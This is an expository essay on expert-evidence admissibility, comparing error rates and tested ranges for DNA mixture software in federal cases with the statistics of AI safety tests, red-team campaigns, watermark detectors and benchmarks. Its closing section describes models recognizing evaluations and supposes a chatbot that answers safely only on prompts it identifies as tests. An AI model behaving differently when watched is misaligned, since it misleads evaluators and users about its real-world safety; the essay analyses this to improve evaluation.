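Two of the Daubert factors, testability and error rate, concern a method's performance, and they cover three separate claims. A method is testable if some experiment could show that it gives wrong answers. It has been tested if someone has run such an experiment. Its error rate is known only if the people who ran the experiment knew the right answers and counted the mistakes.

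In the invented chatbot case, either side could test its scorer on answers that people had already labeled harmful or harmless. Until someone runs that test, the scorer is testable but has no known error rate, no matter how many answers it has scored.

All three claims were in dispute in *United States v. Anderson*, the March 2026 appeal over TrueAllele. Bove sometimes answered an objection about one claim with evidence about another.

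### The gun in Anderson's bag

Pennsylvania police found a gun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's ID and two loaded magazines. Anderson was on parole, and federal prosecutors charged him with possessing the gun unlawfully. Police swabbed the gun for DNA, and the state police laboratory found DNA from several people but could not say with scientific certainty whether Anderson was one of them.

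Investigators then sent the laboratory's data to Cybergenetics, the company that sells TrueAllele. The program calculated that the mixture was 11.5 trillion times more probable if Anderson had contributed to it than if another Caucasian person had. Anderson asked the trial judge to exclude this result. Perlin testified for the government at a two-day hearing, and two experts testified for the defense. The judge admitted the result. Anderson pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal the ruling, so no jury heard the evidence. The appeals court upheld the ruling and his sentence of 78 months.

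### Testable and tested

Anyone with a laboratory can test TrueAllele by mixing DNA from known people and running the program on the data. A low ratio for someone who is in the mixture is a false negative, and a high ratio for someone who is not is a false positive. Bove held that being able to run such tests was enough to decide the testability factor for the government. This is a low standard, since a method that failed every test would also meet it.

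The defense could have run its own tests. The government had offered it the DNA profiles from the gun and from Anderson, about 27,000 other profiles from a university laboratory, and a computer running TrueAllele. Bove thought this was enough for testing, even without the program's source code.

The government cited 42 validation studies to show that the program had been tested. Cybergenetics had also run five programs from other developers on the data from the gun, and Bove wrote that each gave a ratio similar to TrueAllele's. Perlin listed the five ratios in a 2026 Forensic Magazine column, *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*. An older version of likeLTD gave 1,710, Lab Retriever 2,300, LRmix 111 million, a newer version of likeLTD 2.56 trillion, and EuroForMix 17.2 trillion.

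The highest of these ratios is about ten billion times the lowest, so they are similar only in that all favor the hypothesis that Anderson contributed. This spread is less damaging than it sounds, because Lab Retriever and LRmix do not model peak heights directly and so should give smaller ratios. EuroForMix, which does model them, came within a factor of two of TrueAllele.

But this comparison could not produce an error rate, because nobody knows for certain who handled the gun. If all six programs used the same wrong assumption, such as the wrong number of contributors, their results could agree and still be wrong. Running one program repeatedly has the same limit, because its results can be consistent and wrong. Perlin and colleagues found that TrueAllele's ratios for the same evidence typically varied by a factor of about two between runs, which is good consistency for numbers that reach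 into the trillions.

### What the Virginia study counted

The government relied partly on Perlin and colleagues' 2014 study of Virginia casework to establish an error rate. Virginia's state laboratory had adopted a stricter threshold method, which left many DNA mixtures inconclusive or gave them weaker statistics. The laboratory asked Cybergenetics to reanalyze some of these mixtures, and the company compared evidence from 72 criminal cases with the DNA of known people. Of 111 comparisons, 101 gave a likelihood ratio above 1, which Perlin and colleagues call a match.

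The researchers then checked how often the program would match the wrong person. For each of three populations, they generated 10,000 random genotypes by drawing alleles in proportion to their frequency in Virginia's databases. They compared each random genotype with all 101 genotypes that TrueAllele had inferred from the matching evidence, for a total of 3.03 million comparisons, and counted any ratio above 1 as a false positive.

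| Ratio for a randomly generated genotype | Number of comparisons out of 3.03 million |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 100 |
| 10 to 100 | 28 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 |
| Above 10,000 | 0 |

There were 133 false positives in total, or 0.0044 percent, which the study reports as under 0.005 percent. The highest ratio was about 6,000. High ratios were much rarer than low ones, so the false-positive rate depends on the size of the ratio.

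Bove compared TrueAllele's 0.005 percent error rate in the Virginia study with Perlin's estimate that people comparing DNA by hand make errors 2 to 6 percent of the time. The Virginia study also covered two manual methods, but the researchers put only TrueAllele through the 3.03 million comparisons, so the two figures do not come from a head-to-head test. Error rates also vary between software studies. An appeals court admitted STRmix results in 2021 partly because of a study in which the program wrongly implicated about 1 percent of 300,000 people known not to be in a mixture. That is about 200 times the Virginia rate, but the studies used different samples, so the gap does not show which program is better.

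A more basic limitation of the Virginia count is that a useless program could also have an almost perfect false-positive rate. If a program ignored the peaks and put all its probability on one arbitrary genotype, hardly any of the random genotypes would match it. The program would fail only a test of whether it finds people who really are in a mixture. In the Virginia study, Perlin and colleagues could not run that test properly because they used real evidence, and nobody knew for sure who had contributed to it. They treated the 101 matches as correct largely because false positives were so rare.

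Mixtures made in a laboratory solve this problem because the experimenters know whose DNA is in them. Some of the other validation studies used such mixtures, including one that Virginia's laboratory ran without Cybergenetics. The evidence for TrueAllele is therefore broader than the 0.005 percent figure, which by itself measures how rarely the program links a random stranger to evidence it has already matched to someone else.

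### From 133 false positives to one in 146 trillion

Perlin estimated a much smaller error rate, about one in 146 trillion, for a ratio as high as Anderson's.

No one counted 146 trillion of anything. TrueAllele calculated what ratio every possible genotype would get against the evidence from the gun, and added up the population frequencies of all the genotypes that would score at least as high as Anderson's. A short proof shows why the sum had to be tiny. Let $p(g)$ be the share of the population with genotype $g$, and let $q(g)$ be the probability that the program gives this genotype after analyzing the peaks. Perlin and colleagues define the likelihood ratio as the second divided by the first:

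$$LR(g) = \frac{q(g)}{p(g)}$$

If a genotype's ratio is at least $x$, its population share $p(g)$ is at most $q(g)/x$. Adding up all such genotypes gives

$$\sum_{LR(g)\,\ge\, x} p(g) \;\le\; \frac{1}{x}\sum_{LR(g)\,\ge\, x} q(g) \;\le\; \frac{1}{x}$$

The last step holds because the program's probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. So a random person who did not contribute has at most a 1 in $x$ chance of getting a ratio of $x$ or more. In the one-locus example with peaks at 11, 13 and 15, the suspect's ratio was 25, and exactly one person in 25 had the genotype that would produce it. For a ratio of 11.5 trillion, the limit is one in 11.5 trillion, and Perlin's figure is about 13 times smaller.

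The arithmetic is valid, but it mostly restates the likelihood ratio. The trial judge, Brann (2023), recognized this in *United States v. Anderson*, writing that Perlin had used "error rate" for two fundamentally distinct things. The figure of one in 146 trillion described the result for one defendant, and the challenged program had calculated it with the same mathematics. Brann therefore refused to treat it as the method's error rate and relied on the Virginia count instead. On appeal, Bove listed both figures as error rates without mentioning the distinction. This probably did not affect the outcome, since the counted rate was low enough to favor admission.

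Even the counted rates caused confusion in court. Brann's opinion repeats testimony that gives one in a million as 0.00001 percent instead of 0.0001 percent. Several paragraphs later, he calls the discussion of error rates "less than clear".

The Virginia count supports a much weaker claim than one in 146 trillion. None of the 3.03 million comparisons produced a ratio above 10,000, so the true rate of such ratios is probably below about one in a million, if the comparisons were independent. They were not fully independent, because they reused the same 101 pieces of evidence. The remaining factor of 146 million comes entirely from theory, and it holds only if the model is right about the people to whom a court applies it.

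The model assumes that an innocent suspect is like a random draw from the population, which isn't true of the real contributor's close relatives. In the one-locus example, the contributor's innocent brother would also get a ratio of 25 about one time in three. The effect is weaker over a full set of loci but does not disappear. *Assessing Adventitious Matches of Non-Donors Related to True Contributors* (2025) simulated siblings, parents and children of people whose DNA was in mixtures. The program correctly excluded most of these relatives, but some got ratios of a million or more despite contributing no DNA.

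The population frequencies must also be right for the group in question. *Decreased accuracy of forensic DNA mixture analysis*, a 2024 simulation study, found that the analysis is less accurate for groups with lower genetic diversity. An error rate measured on one group may therefore be too low for another.

The proof also requires the analysis to be independent of the suspect's profile. TrueAllele helps ensure this by inferring genotypes before comparing them with anyone's profile. The analysis would no longer be independent if an analyst who knew the suspect's profile adjusted the settings until the likelihood ratio rose.

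None of this accounts for mistakes in handling samples. If a laboratory mislabeled one tube in a million, the risk of a mislabeled tube would be 146 million times the quoted risk. A jury that heard only the smaller number would misunderstand how a false match is likely to happen.

### Bugs and analysts' choices

Anderson argued that the error rates left out faults in the software. His lawyer cited testimony that programs average six errors per thousand lines of code, and suggested that such an error could change a likelihood ratio. Perlin replied that this was "hypothetically possible" but that extensive testing had produced no such case.

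Bove considered the argument little more than speculation. The defense had a log of code changes, including bug fixes, and one of its experts had examined TrueAllele's code in an earlier case. But the defense had not connected the industry average to any actual fault in the program.

This reply is convincing about the average. Many bugs never affect a program's results, and a single one can ruin them, so the number of bugs per line is a poor guide to the number of wrong answers. A test on known samples covers the whole program, bugs included, but it can only reveal bugs that those samples trigger in the version tested. Virginia sent its cases to Cybergenetics in late 2011, more than two years before the company changed how TrueAllele calculates the ratio, so the 0.005 percent probably describes the older calculation.

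Anderson had a better point when he argued that the rates left out mistakes by the people operating the program. The Virginia researchers changed the person they compared with the evidence 30,000 times but reused the same analysis of the evidence. If an operator had entered the wrong number of contributors, the count would not have shown it.

The assumed number of contributors can greatly change the likelihood ratio. *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (2022) tested MaSTR with that number set one higher than the true number. When three people had contributed equal amounts of DNA, the average ratio for one of them fell from about 5 quadrillion to 19 billion, while another's rose from 26 billion to 481 trillion. When they had contributed in proportions of 1 to 2 to 10, the ratios hardly changed. In both mixtures, the ratios still strongly supported including all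 three true contributors. Perlin and colleagues reported that for TrueAllele the assumed number makes little difference as long as it is high enough.

Anderson correctly complained that the quoted error rates did not include operator error. Bove answered that TrueAllele's operators have less discretion than fingerprint examiners, whose method the same court had accepted in 2004, and that the defense could have used tests to find any operator error that changed the result. The second answer concerns only whether someone could measure operator error.

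### Zero harmful answers in 520

The developer in the invented chatbot case found no harmful answers to 520 prompts, which sounds better than any of these results. The chatbot's true rate of harmful answers could still be above zero.

If the chatbot answers harmfully at a true rate $p$ and the 520 prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful answer is $(1-p)^{520}$. This falls to 5 percent when $p$ is 0.57 percent, or one in 174. At any higher rate, the test would have had more than a 95 percent chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Statisticians call 0.57 percent the 95 percent upper bound. The test is good evidence against rates above this bound but much weaker evidence against rates below it.

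*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean result proves as harm becomes rarer. A red team tries to provoke a system into harmful behavior. Kaur uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests. The last column below, derived from her figures, shows how strongly a clean result favors the hypothesis that the true rate is half the one listed.

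| True harm rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% | Likelihood ratio in favor of half that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 1.03 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 1.003 |

So the developer's test could be strong evidence if the claimant alleged that one answer in 100 was harmful, but it would be nearly worthless against an allegation of one in 10,000, because a chatbot with that error rate would pass almost every time. At a million conversations a day, that rate would still mean 100 harmful ones.

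Kaur argues against dismissing safety tests altogether, and her calculations support her. If the dispute is whether the harm rate is 1 percent or 0.5 percent, even a test with one harmful answer in 520 favors the lower rate by a factor of about 7, because the higher rate predicts about five harmful answers. A court that treated any failure as proof of danger would misread such a test.

For rare harms, better attacks help more than longer lists of prompts. Kaur gives an invented example of a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. A safe model is then 9 times as likely as an unsafe one to withstand the campaign, so a failed campaign is evidence that the model under test is safe. If the campaign succeeded against 85 percent of safe models, a safe model would be only 1.5 times as likely to withstand it, and a failure would be weaker evidence.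 An evaluator therefore needs to know how often the attack works on both safe and unsafe models. Each campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because a skilled attacker bases each prompt on the answer to the last.

### When the prompts resemble one another

The 0.57 percent depends on the prompts being independent. Evaluators often write a few dozen templates and vary the wording of each, and a chatbot that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Suppose the developer's 520 prompts came from 26 templates with 20 versions each, and the correlation between results from the same template was 0.5. (At 0 the versions are independent, and at 1 all 20 always give the same result.) A standard correction estimates how many independent prompts would carry the same information:

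$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{520}{1 + (20-1)\times 0.5} \approx 50$$

No failures in 50 independent prompts gives an upper bound of about 6 percent on the failure rate, roughly ten times the original 0.57 percent. Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate and recommends modeling the correlation directly with a beta-binomial distribution, which gives a bound of about 3.2 percent with the same inputs. An expert could defend that figure more easily than the 6 percent, but both are far above the original, and readers cannot see the problem from a report that states only the number of prompts.

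Published evaluations seldom include the information needed to make this correction. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave both an exact number of harmful outcomes and an exact total. None of the documents reported how strongly the results were correlated.

One of her examples is the document that accompanied Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. It reported harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95 percent range of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But the evaluators sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the document did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful answer, but not the share of answers that are harmful, which matters more to users.

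### When the scorer makes mistakes

The calculations so far have assumed that the scorer is always right. In *Anderson*, Bove followed earlier cases in concentrating on false positives, which could lead to an innocent person's conviction. In the chatbot case, the two sides benefit from opposite errors. The developer's zero may be too low if its scorer misses harmful answers, and the claimant's 14 may be too high if the claimant's scorer flags harmless ones. A court should therefore ask each side about the error that helps it.

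Suppose the developer's scorer flags 80 percent of harmful answers and no harmless ones. Then 0.57 percent is an upper bound on the rate of flagged answers, and the bound on harmful answers is 0.57 / 0.8 = 0.72 percent. This correction is smaller than the one for similar prompts. If both apply, the beta-binomial bound rises from 3.2 to about 4 percent.

False flags have a much larger effect on the claimant's result. Suppose the claimant's scorer also catches 80 percent of harmful answers but wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If 5 of the 1,000 answers were harmful, the scorer would catch 4 of them and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 995. That makes 14, the number it reported. The general formula is

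$$\text{harm rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false-flag rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false-flag rate}} = \frac{0.014 - 0.01}{0.8 - 0.01} \approx 0.5\%$$

The developer's test is compatible with any harm rate up to 0.57 percent, or 0.72 percent after correcting for missed answers. So zero in 520 and 14 in 1,000 can both be accurate results from a chatbot that gives about one harmful answer in every 200. The two tests may not have measured the same thing, however, since they used different prompts and different versions of the chatbot.

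The claimant's estimate is very sensitive to the false-flag rate:

| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | Harm rate implied by 14 flags in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.75% |
| 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 1.4% | 0 |

This rate is hard to measure precisely enough. If the claimant's side tried the scorer on 1,000 answers known to be harmless and it flagged 10, the actual false-flag rate could plausibly be from 0.5 to 1.8 percent. The implied harm rate would then range from zero to about 1.2 percent, before allowing for chance variation in the count of 14.

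An easier solution is for people to read the 14 flagged answers and decide which are harmful, which removes most of the uncertainty about false flags. To find harmful answers the scorer missed, they would also have to read a sample of the other 986. The developer has no flagged answers to check, but reading 520 answers takes only a few days, and a party that relied on an AI scorer without doing so should expect to be asked why.

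The developer cannot use the statistics for the claimant's scorer either. A scorer that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers would flag about five in 520, and would have only a 0.5 percent chance of flagging none, as the developer's scorer did. The developer's scorer is evidently much less likely to flag an answer, so it may also miss more of the harmful ones.

### A detector with an unstable error rate

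These corrections treat a scorer's error rates as fixed, so that rates measured once apply to new answers. That assumption fails badly for some AI tools. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested three text-watermarking methods against the Daubert factors. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model adds to its text so that a detector can identify it as AI-generated. Two methods, KGW and Unigram, make the model favor certain words, which the detector counts. The third was an open-source version of SynthID-Text, which Google developed and uses.

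The researchers generated 30 short watermarked texts with each method and ran the detectors on the unaltered texts. KGW's detector missed 70 percent of them, SynthID's 80 percent and Unigram's 83 percent.

They then had a small language model paraphrase the texts and kept only the paraphrases that stayed close to the original meaning. When a detector had identified the original, it almost always missed the paraphrase. KGW's missed all 100 of these paraphrases, Unigram's all 41 and SynthID's 58 of 59. These totals overstate the amount of evidence for the same reason as the chatbot prompts drawn from templates. All 100 of KGW's paraphrases came from just 9 texts, because its detector had identified only 9 of the 30 originals.

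Tamim and Khan measured false positives on paraphrases of human-written text. The KGW and Unigram detectors flagged none of 237, but the SynthID detector flagged 10 of 184, or 5.4 percent. One of the 10 was a standard sentence from typing tests.

SynthID's results also depended heavily on where the researchers set the cut-off. The detector scores each text, and the cut-off was 0.5, with a narrow band on either side in which it labels the text uncertain. Nearly all the useful scores fell between 0.487 and 0.558, so moving the cut-off by 10 percent, or 0.05, crossed most of that range and changed 93.6 percent of the verdicts. An expert could therefore quote very different error rates for the same detector by choosing a slightly different cut-off.

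Tamim and Khan concluded that all three methods satisfy the Daubert factors of testability and peer review, partly satisfy general acceptance, and fail on error rate and standards. They objected that the error rates they measured were high and changed with the configuration and with any rewording of the text, so a rate from one experiment does not apply to a document in a court case.

They also tried their own scoring system, with 12 criteria and a maximum of 60 points. Unigram scored highest, with exactly the 40 points needed for a conditional pass, although its detector had missed more texts than either of the others. The researchers took this as a warning that checklists can give a method a high score for being well documented and easy to test, even when it performs poorly.

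Their figures need some caution. The texts were only 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), which gives a detector little data in which to find a statistical pattern. SynthID's detector recognized 20 percent of unaltered watermarked texts here, compared with 99.8 percent in an earlier and larger study that they cite, by Liang and colleagues. In that earlier study, moderate paraphrasing reduced the rate to 49.8 percent. Both studies may be right about the texts they used, so an expert who wanted to give a court the detector's error rate would first have to show which study's texts were more like the document in dispute.

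## Whether a method that works in general works in this case

An error rate describes the samples on which someone measured it, and the sample in a lawsuit may be different.

A method has foundational validity if tests on known samples have shown that it gives accurate results under stated conditions. It has validity as applied if whoever used it in the case did so properly and under those conditions. These two kinds of validity correspond roughly to requirements (c) and (d) of Rule 702. Fit, which belongs to requirement (a), is whether the result bears on the question in dispute. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court gave the example of the phases of the moon, which can help show whether a certain night was dark but not, without further evidence, whether someone was likely to behave irrationally that night.

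Each of these can fail while the others hold. A careful analyst may run a program that nobody has tested on DNA mixtures whose contributors are known. A well-tested program may be run on a sample with more contributors than any sample it was tested on. A sound program may be run properly and show whose DNA is on a gun when the parties disagree only about how it got there.

### Eight or nine cells on a gun

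In September 2015, a neighbor told the police that Daniel Gissantaner, a convicted felon, had a gun. Officers found a pistol in his house, in a locked chest that belonged to a housemate. The housemate, also a convicted felon, had the only key and gave conflicting accounts of how the gun got there. Prosecutors charged Gissantaner with possessing the gun, a charge that carried a sentence of at least 15 years. Their case depended almost entirely on skin cells from the gun.

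The Michigan State Police laboratory concluded that the cells came from three people. STRmix attributed 68 percent of the DNA to one of them, 25 percent to another and 7 percent to the third. The third person's share was about 49 picograms (trillionths of a gram), the amount in eight or nine cells. The program calculated a likelihood ratio of 49 million in favor of Gissantaner being a contributor.

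In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2019), Judge Janet Neff of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan excluded this STRmix result, though she stressed that she was not condemning the program. She had appointed two experts, Michael Coble and Dan Krane, who both accepted STRmix in general. Coble thought the laboratory had applied it properly to the gun, but Krane thought the sample lay outside the range in which the laboratory had validated the program.

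They disagreed about internal validation, in which each laboratory tests a program with its own chemicals, instruments and procedures after the developer has tested it. Krane explained that this second round of testing is meant to confirm that the program performs as the developer promised and to find the point at which analysts should stop relying on it. He told the judge that she needed to know "what are the limits beyond which we should be suspect of STRmix results". The laboratory's validation summary gave no such limits for small samples.

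The government then filed two tables of further tests, including mixtures with even smaller contributors. But the tables left out the likelihood ratios and the rates of false positives and false negatives. One table drew on old criminal cases, in which nobody knew for certain who had contributed DNA. Neff concluded that the government had not shown that STRmix had been adequately tested under the conditions of this case. The laboratory had been using STRmix in casework for just over three months when it analyzed the gun.

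### Why the appeals court admitted the result

An appeals court reversed the ruling in March 2021. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, Sutton (2021) wrote that Neff had misunderstood the testability factor, which asks whether a method can be tested. Disputes about the quality of the testing generally go to the jury.

Sutton then used the laboratory's records to assess the separate requirement of reliable application. The laboratory had tested one mixture in which a contributor supplied 4 percent of the DNA, and another in which a contributor supplied 26 picograms. Its additional data included a laboratory-made mixture that was harder than the gun sample on both measures, with one contributor supplying 3.2 percent of the DNA, or 32 picograms. The FBI had also validated STRmix at levels below those in the case, and Gissantaner had offered no study showing that the program failed at such levels.

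These records showed that the sample was within the tested range, but not how well STRmix had performed at that end of the range. Krane's objection was sound, since a test can't establish accuracy if its results aren't reported. Sutton answered that the government had offered more data and Neff had declined it. He added that if the figures did not exist, the defense could raise their absence in cross-examination. He also gave Krane's opinion less weight because Krane was president of the firm that employed Gissantaner's expert and had worked on the case for the defense.

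Another of Sutton's arguments is weaker. He found it puzzling that Neff doubted STRmix's handling of a 7 percent contributor when the 7 percent figure came from STRmix. But STRmix could be accurate enough to estimate someone's share of a mixture without being accurate enough to infer that person's genotype, which is a different task.

Sutton pointed out that the tiny amount of DNA might help the defense. Gissantaner lived with the owner of the chest, so a few of his cells could have reached the gun through a handshake or a shared kitchen object. This is a problem of fit, because the charge was possession and STRmix addresses only whose DNA was on the gun. The problem did not make the evidence inadmissible, but the prosecution would still have to prove that Gissantaner possessed the gun.

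The decision predates the 2023 amendment to Rule 702. Sutton found that the laboratory had applied the method reliably, so the result would probably be the same today. But if a trial judge is not persuaded that a method was applied reliably, the amended text makes it harder to leave that question to cross-examination.

### The 20 percent limit

Krane and Neff had both cited a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel that advised the White House. PCAST considered STRmix and TrueAllele reliable for DNA mixtures from three people if the minor contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA and there was enough DNA overall. Gissantaner's supposed share was about a third of that minimum percentage.

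PCAST set the limit where the published evidence stopped. It had not found that the programs failed beyond that point, and it expected the range to grow as laboratories published more studies. In a 2017 addendum, it advised judges to check whether those studies covered samples like the one in dispute, including the amount and quality of the DNA, the number of contributors and the share from the person of interest.

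STRmix's developers replied in 2018 with a study of 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories. Judges have read it differently. Sutton cited it as evidence that laboratories had validated STRmix for contributors with a small percentage of the DNA. Curiel (2024), in *United States v. Ortiz*, read it as establishing that STRmix is valid for up to five contributors when the person of interest supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA. On Curiel's reading, the study raised PCAST's limit on the number of contributors but did not lower its 20 percent minimum, so it would not have covered the mixture in Gissantaner's case. In a 2020 case, a federal judge in Minnesota examined this study and one by the FBI, and accepted STRmix for up to four contributors.

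### Five contributors or six

Curiel had to decide what to do when nobody knows whether a sample is inside the tested range. San Diego police had found a handgun in a car carrying Francisco Ortiz and three other people. The police laboratory had validated STRmix for up to five contributors, and its policy was not to compare samples with six or more. Its analyst, Adam Dutra, estimated that the swab from the gun held DNA from five people. The program then gave a ratio of 542 million for Ortiz.

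Ortiz accepted that STRmix works on five-person mixtures, but argued that this one probably had six contributors. Krane, testifying for the defense, saw twelve peaks at several loci, which would take at least six people if all the peaks were genuine. Dutra dismissed two of the twelve as artefacts, but conceded that he could not rule out a sixth person.

Other facts suggested that the count was too low. Two of the people in the car were mother and daughter, who share at least one allele at every locus, and shared alleles merge into one peak. Nobody had told Dutra about them. The sample was smaller than recommended, and he had used up some of it in repeated runs, so alleles could have dropped out.

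Curiel also relied on general error rates. In the study of 31 laboratories, analysts miscounted the people in 64 percent of five-person mixtures and in every six-person mixture, always counting too few. He took this as strong evidence that Dutra had also counted too few.

That inference resembles the prosecutor's fallacy. The study shows how often analysts undercount six-person samples, but Curiel needed to know how often a sample counted as five-person actually has six contributors. Suppose laboratories receive 100 five-person samples for every ten six-person ones, and analysts mistake every six-person sample for five. They would correctly count 36 of the five-person samples, so 10 of the 46 samples they called five, or 22 percent, would have six contributors. If both sizes were equally common, the figure would be 74 percent. The error rates alone therefore do not show that Dutra was probably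 wrong. The twelve peaks, the related passengers and the depleted sample are better reasons for doubt, and the government had to prove that the count was reliable.

The government also argued that miscounting the contributors would not matter. Miscounting tends to lower the ratio for true contributors, and when it implicates a non-contributor, the ratio is usually small. In the laboratory's study of undercounted five-person mixtures, the highest ratio for a non-contributor was 539, about a million times smaller than Ortiz's.

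The argument is substantial, but no study had tested it on six-person mixtures. Curiel noted that the pattern had already changed as mixtures grew. With three or four contributors, the program falsely implicated people only when analysts assumed too many contributors. With five, it also did so when they assumed too few. If the number of contributors made no difference, the laboratory could have run six-person samples as five-person ones, but it refused to. Curiel found too great an analytical gap between the existing studies and the government's claim, which was the ground for exclusion in *Joiner*.

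He had a precedent in *United States v. Williams* (2019), in which another California judge excluded results from a program called Bullet. The laboratory had validated Bullet for four contributors, and the sample may have had five. Running the program with five contributors gave a much lower ratio than running it with four.

### What the NIST review dropped and kept

Three months after *Ortiz*, the Ninth Circuit considered *United States v. Jazzmon Russell* (2024), in which the trial judge had not examined the tested range at all. Russell had asked the judge to exclude STRmix results that linked him to guns in his car. The judge refused, saying only that the government's expert "qualifies". The Ninth Circuit vacated the conviction and sent the case back for a finding on reliability.

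The laboratory seemed to have validated STRmix only for mixtures of up to three people, but one of Russell's samples was assumed to contain DNA from four. The trial record also did not give Russell's share of the DNA or the exact amount in the samples. The court did not hold that STRmix was unreliable, and its unpublished opinion does not bind later courts.

The court relied partly on a 2021 draft of NIST's review of DNA mixtures. According to the draft, outsiders had too little public data to assess how reliable the programs and laboratories were, and there were no established criteria for judging reliability on complex mixtures with little DNA. The final version, published in December 2024, dropped the second criticism. In *Anderson*, Bove cited that deletion and the lack of a hearing in Russell's case as reasons not to follow *Russell*.

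The final version, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), kept the criticism about data in slightly different words. It concludes that publicly accessible validation data lack the detail an outsider would need for an independent assessment. Several laboratories had invited the team to inspect unpublished validation studies in private. The team declined because readers would still be unable to check the data and would have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

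They also gave up their original aim of rating these programs' overall reliability, mainly because no true likelihood ratio exists to compare the results with. They call it "inappropriate to transfer any global reliability statements to a specific case". An expert needs results from known samples about as complex as the one in dispute.

Such samples can be scarce even after thousands of tests, because several factors make a mixture complex. Suppose a laboratory distinguishes five numbers of contributors, five amounts of DNA, five shares of that DNA from the person of interest and three levels of degradation, which makes 375 combinations. If the 2,825 mixtures from the 31 laboratories were spread evenly, each combination would have seven or eight. Real validation samples cluster around the easier combinations, so some of the hard ones may have none.

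Bove correctly replied that admissibility has never depended on external review, but that does not answer the demand for similar samples, which concerns whether an expert applied a method reliably. The government had a better answer in *Anderson* itself, because one of the peer-reviewed TrueAllele studies covered mixtures of up to ten people.

### Who decides when a sample is outside the range

These courts reached different results but asked similar questions.

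| Case | What the laboratory had tested | Sample in the case | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gissantaner* | Contributors down to 3.2 percent and 32 picograms | A contributor at 7 percent and 49 picograms | Excluded in 2019, admitted on appeal in 2021 |
| *Williams* | Up to four contributors | Possibly five or more | Excluded |
| *Ortiz* | Up to five contributors | Probably six or more | Excluded |
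| *Russell* | Apparently up to three contributors | Four assumed in one sample | Sent back for a finding |

The cases suggest a working rule. If a laboratory has tested a method on samples at least as difficult as the one in dispute, the jury usually weighs any complaints about the quality of those tests. If the laboratory has not, the party offering the evidence must show with data why the results should carry over, and a judge may exclude the evidence if that party cannot. No appeals court has adopted this as a general rule, and *Ortiz* and *Williams* are trial rulings that other judges need not follow.

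Prosecutors argue that the tested range should affect only how much weight jurors give the evidence, not whether they hear it. Accuracy seldom drops sharply at the point where a laboratory stopped testing. STRmix also gives lower likelihood ratios when there is less DNA, so the ratio already reflects some of the added uncertainty. Excluding the result may deprive the jury of highly informative evidence, when the defense could instead tell jurors that nobody had tested the method on such a sample.

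That argument works when a sample is slightly beyond the tested range and the results near the edge are good. It is much weaker when nobody knows how performance changes beyond the range, because jurors have no basis for deciding how far to discount the result. Curiel added that jurors who concluded that six people had contributed would find it hard to disregard the figure of 542 million, even though it was calculated for five. Rule 702(d) also supports having the judge decide, because a program's performance on kinds of sample it hasn't been tested on is part of whether the expert applied it reliably, which the judge must find more likely than not.

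### Does a benchmark measure what its name suggests?

The same questions arise for AI evaluations, starting with what the test measures. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many are named after a broad property, such as safety or reasoning, but test only a narrow sample of it. Researchers use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. They found recurring problems in the definitions of the properties, the tasks and the scoring, which undermined the claims based on the results.

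A safety benchmark might count how often a chatbot refuses blunt requests for help with crimes. A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score, and so would one that refused criminal requests but gave dangerously wrong doses to people who asked about their medicines. If a user followed that advice and was injured, the benchmark could be accurate and still fit the case poorly. Even for criminal requests, testing a single wording may not be enough, as the 2026 comparison of five models across different phrasings showed.

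A tested range is also harder to define for prompts than for DNA. A laboratory with good results at 26 and 500 picograms can reasonably expect good results at 49, because accuracy tends to fall gradually as the amount of DNA decreases. Prompts have no comparable scale on which a question about medicines would lie between one about explosives and one about tax fraud, so good results on explosives and tax fraud are only weak evidence of good results on medicines.

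The system around the model also matters, including tools such as web search and any filters that block dangerous exchanges. An evaluator who tests the bare model isn't testing what customers use. That may be the right test for a dispute about someone who obtained the model without its filters, but the wrong one for a dispute about an ordinary customer.

### When a model can recognize a test

A product can behave differently when it is being tested, whereas DNA does not change its behavior when a laboratory validates its software. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them, so the test measurements were accurate but did not show how much the cars polluted on the road.

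A language model may learn to distinguish tests from real conversations without anyone programming it to do so. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. This finding doesn't show that models behave better in tests, which an evaluator would have to establish separately.

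If a chatbot can recognize test prompts, a test that finds no harmful answers could be much weaker evidence about ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot recognizes 90 percent of an evaluator's 520 prompts as a test and never answers those harmfully. Only the other 52 prompts provide information about ordinary use. If the chatbot answers 2 percent of unrecognized prompts harmfully, it still has a 35 percent chance of giving no harmful answers in the test. When the test finds none, the 95 percent upper bound on the chatbot's harm rate in ordinary use is about 5.6 percent, roughly ten times the bound the evaluator would calculate from all 520 prompts.

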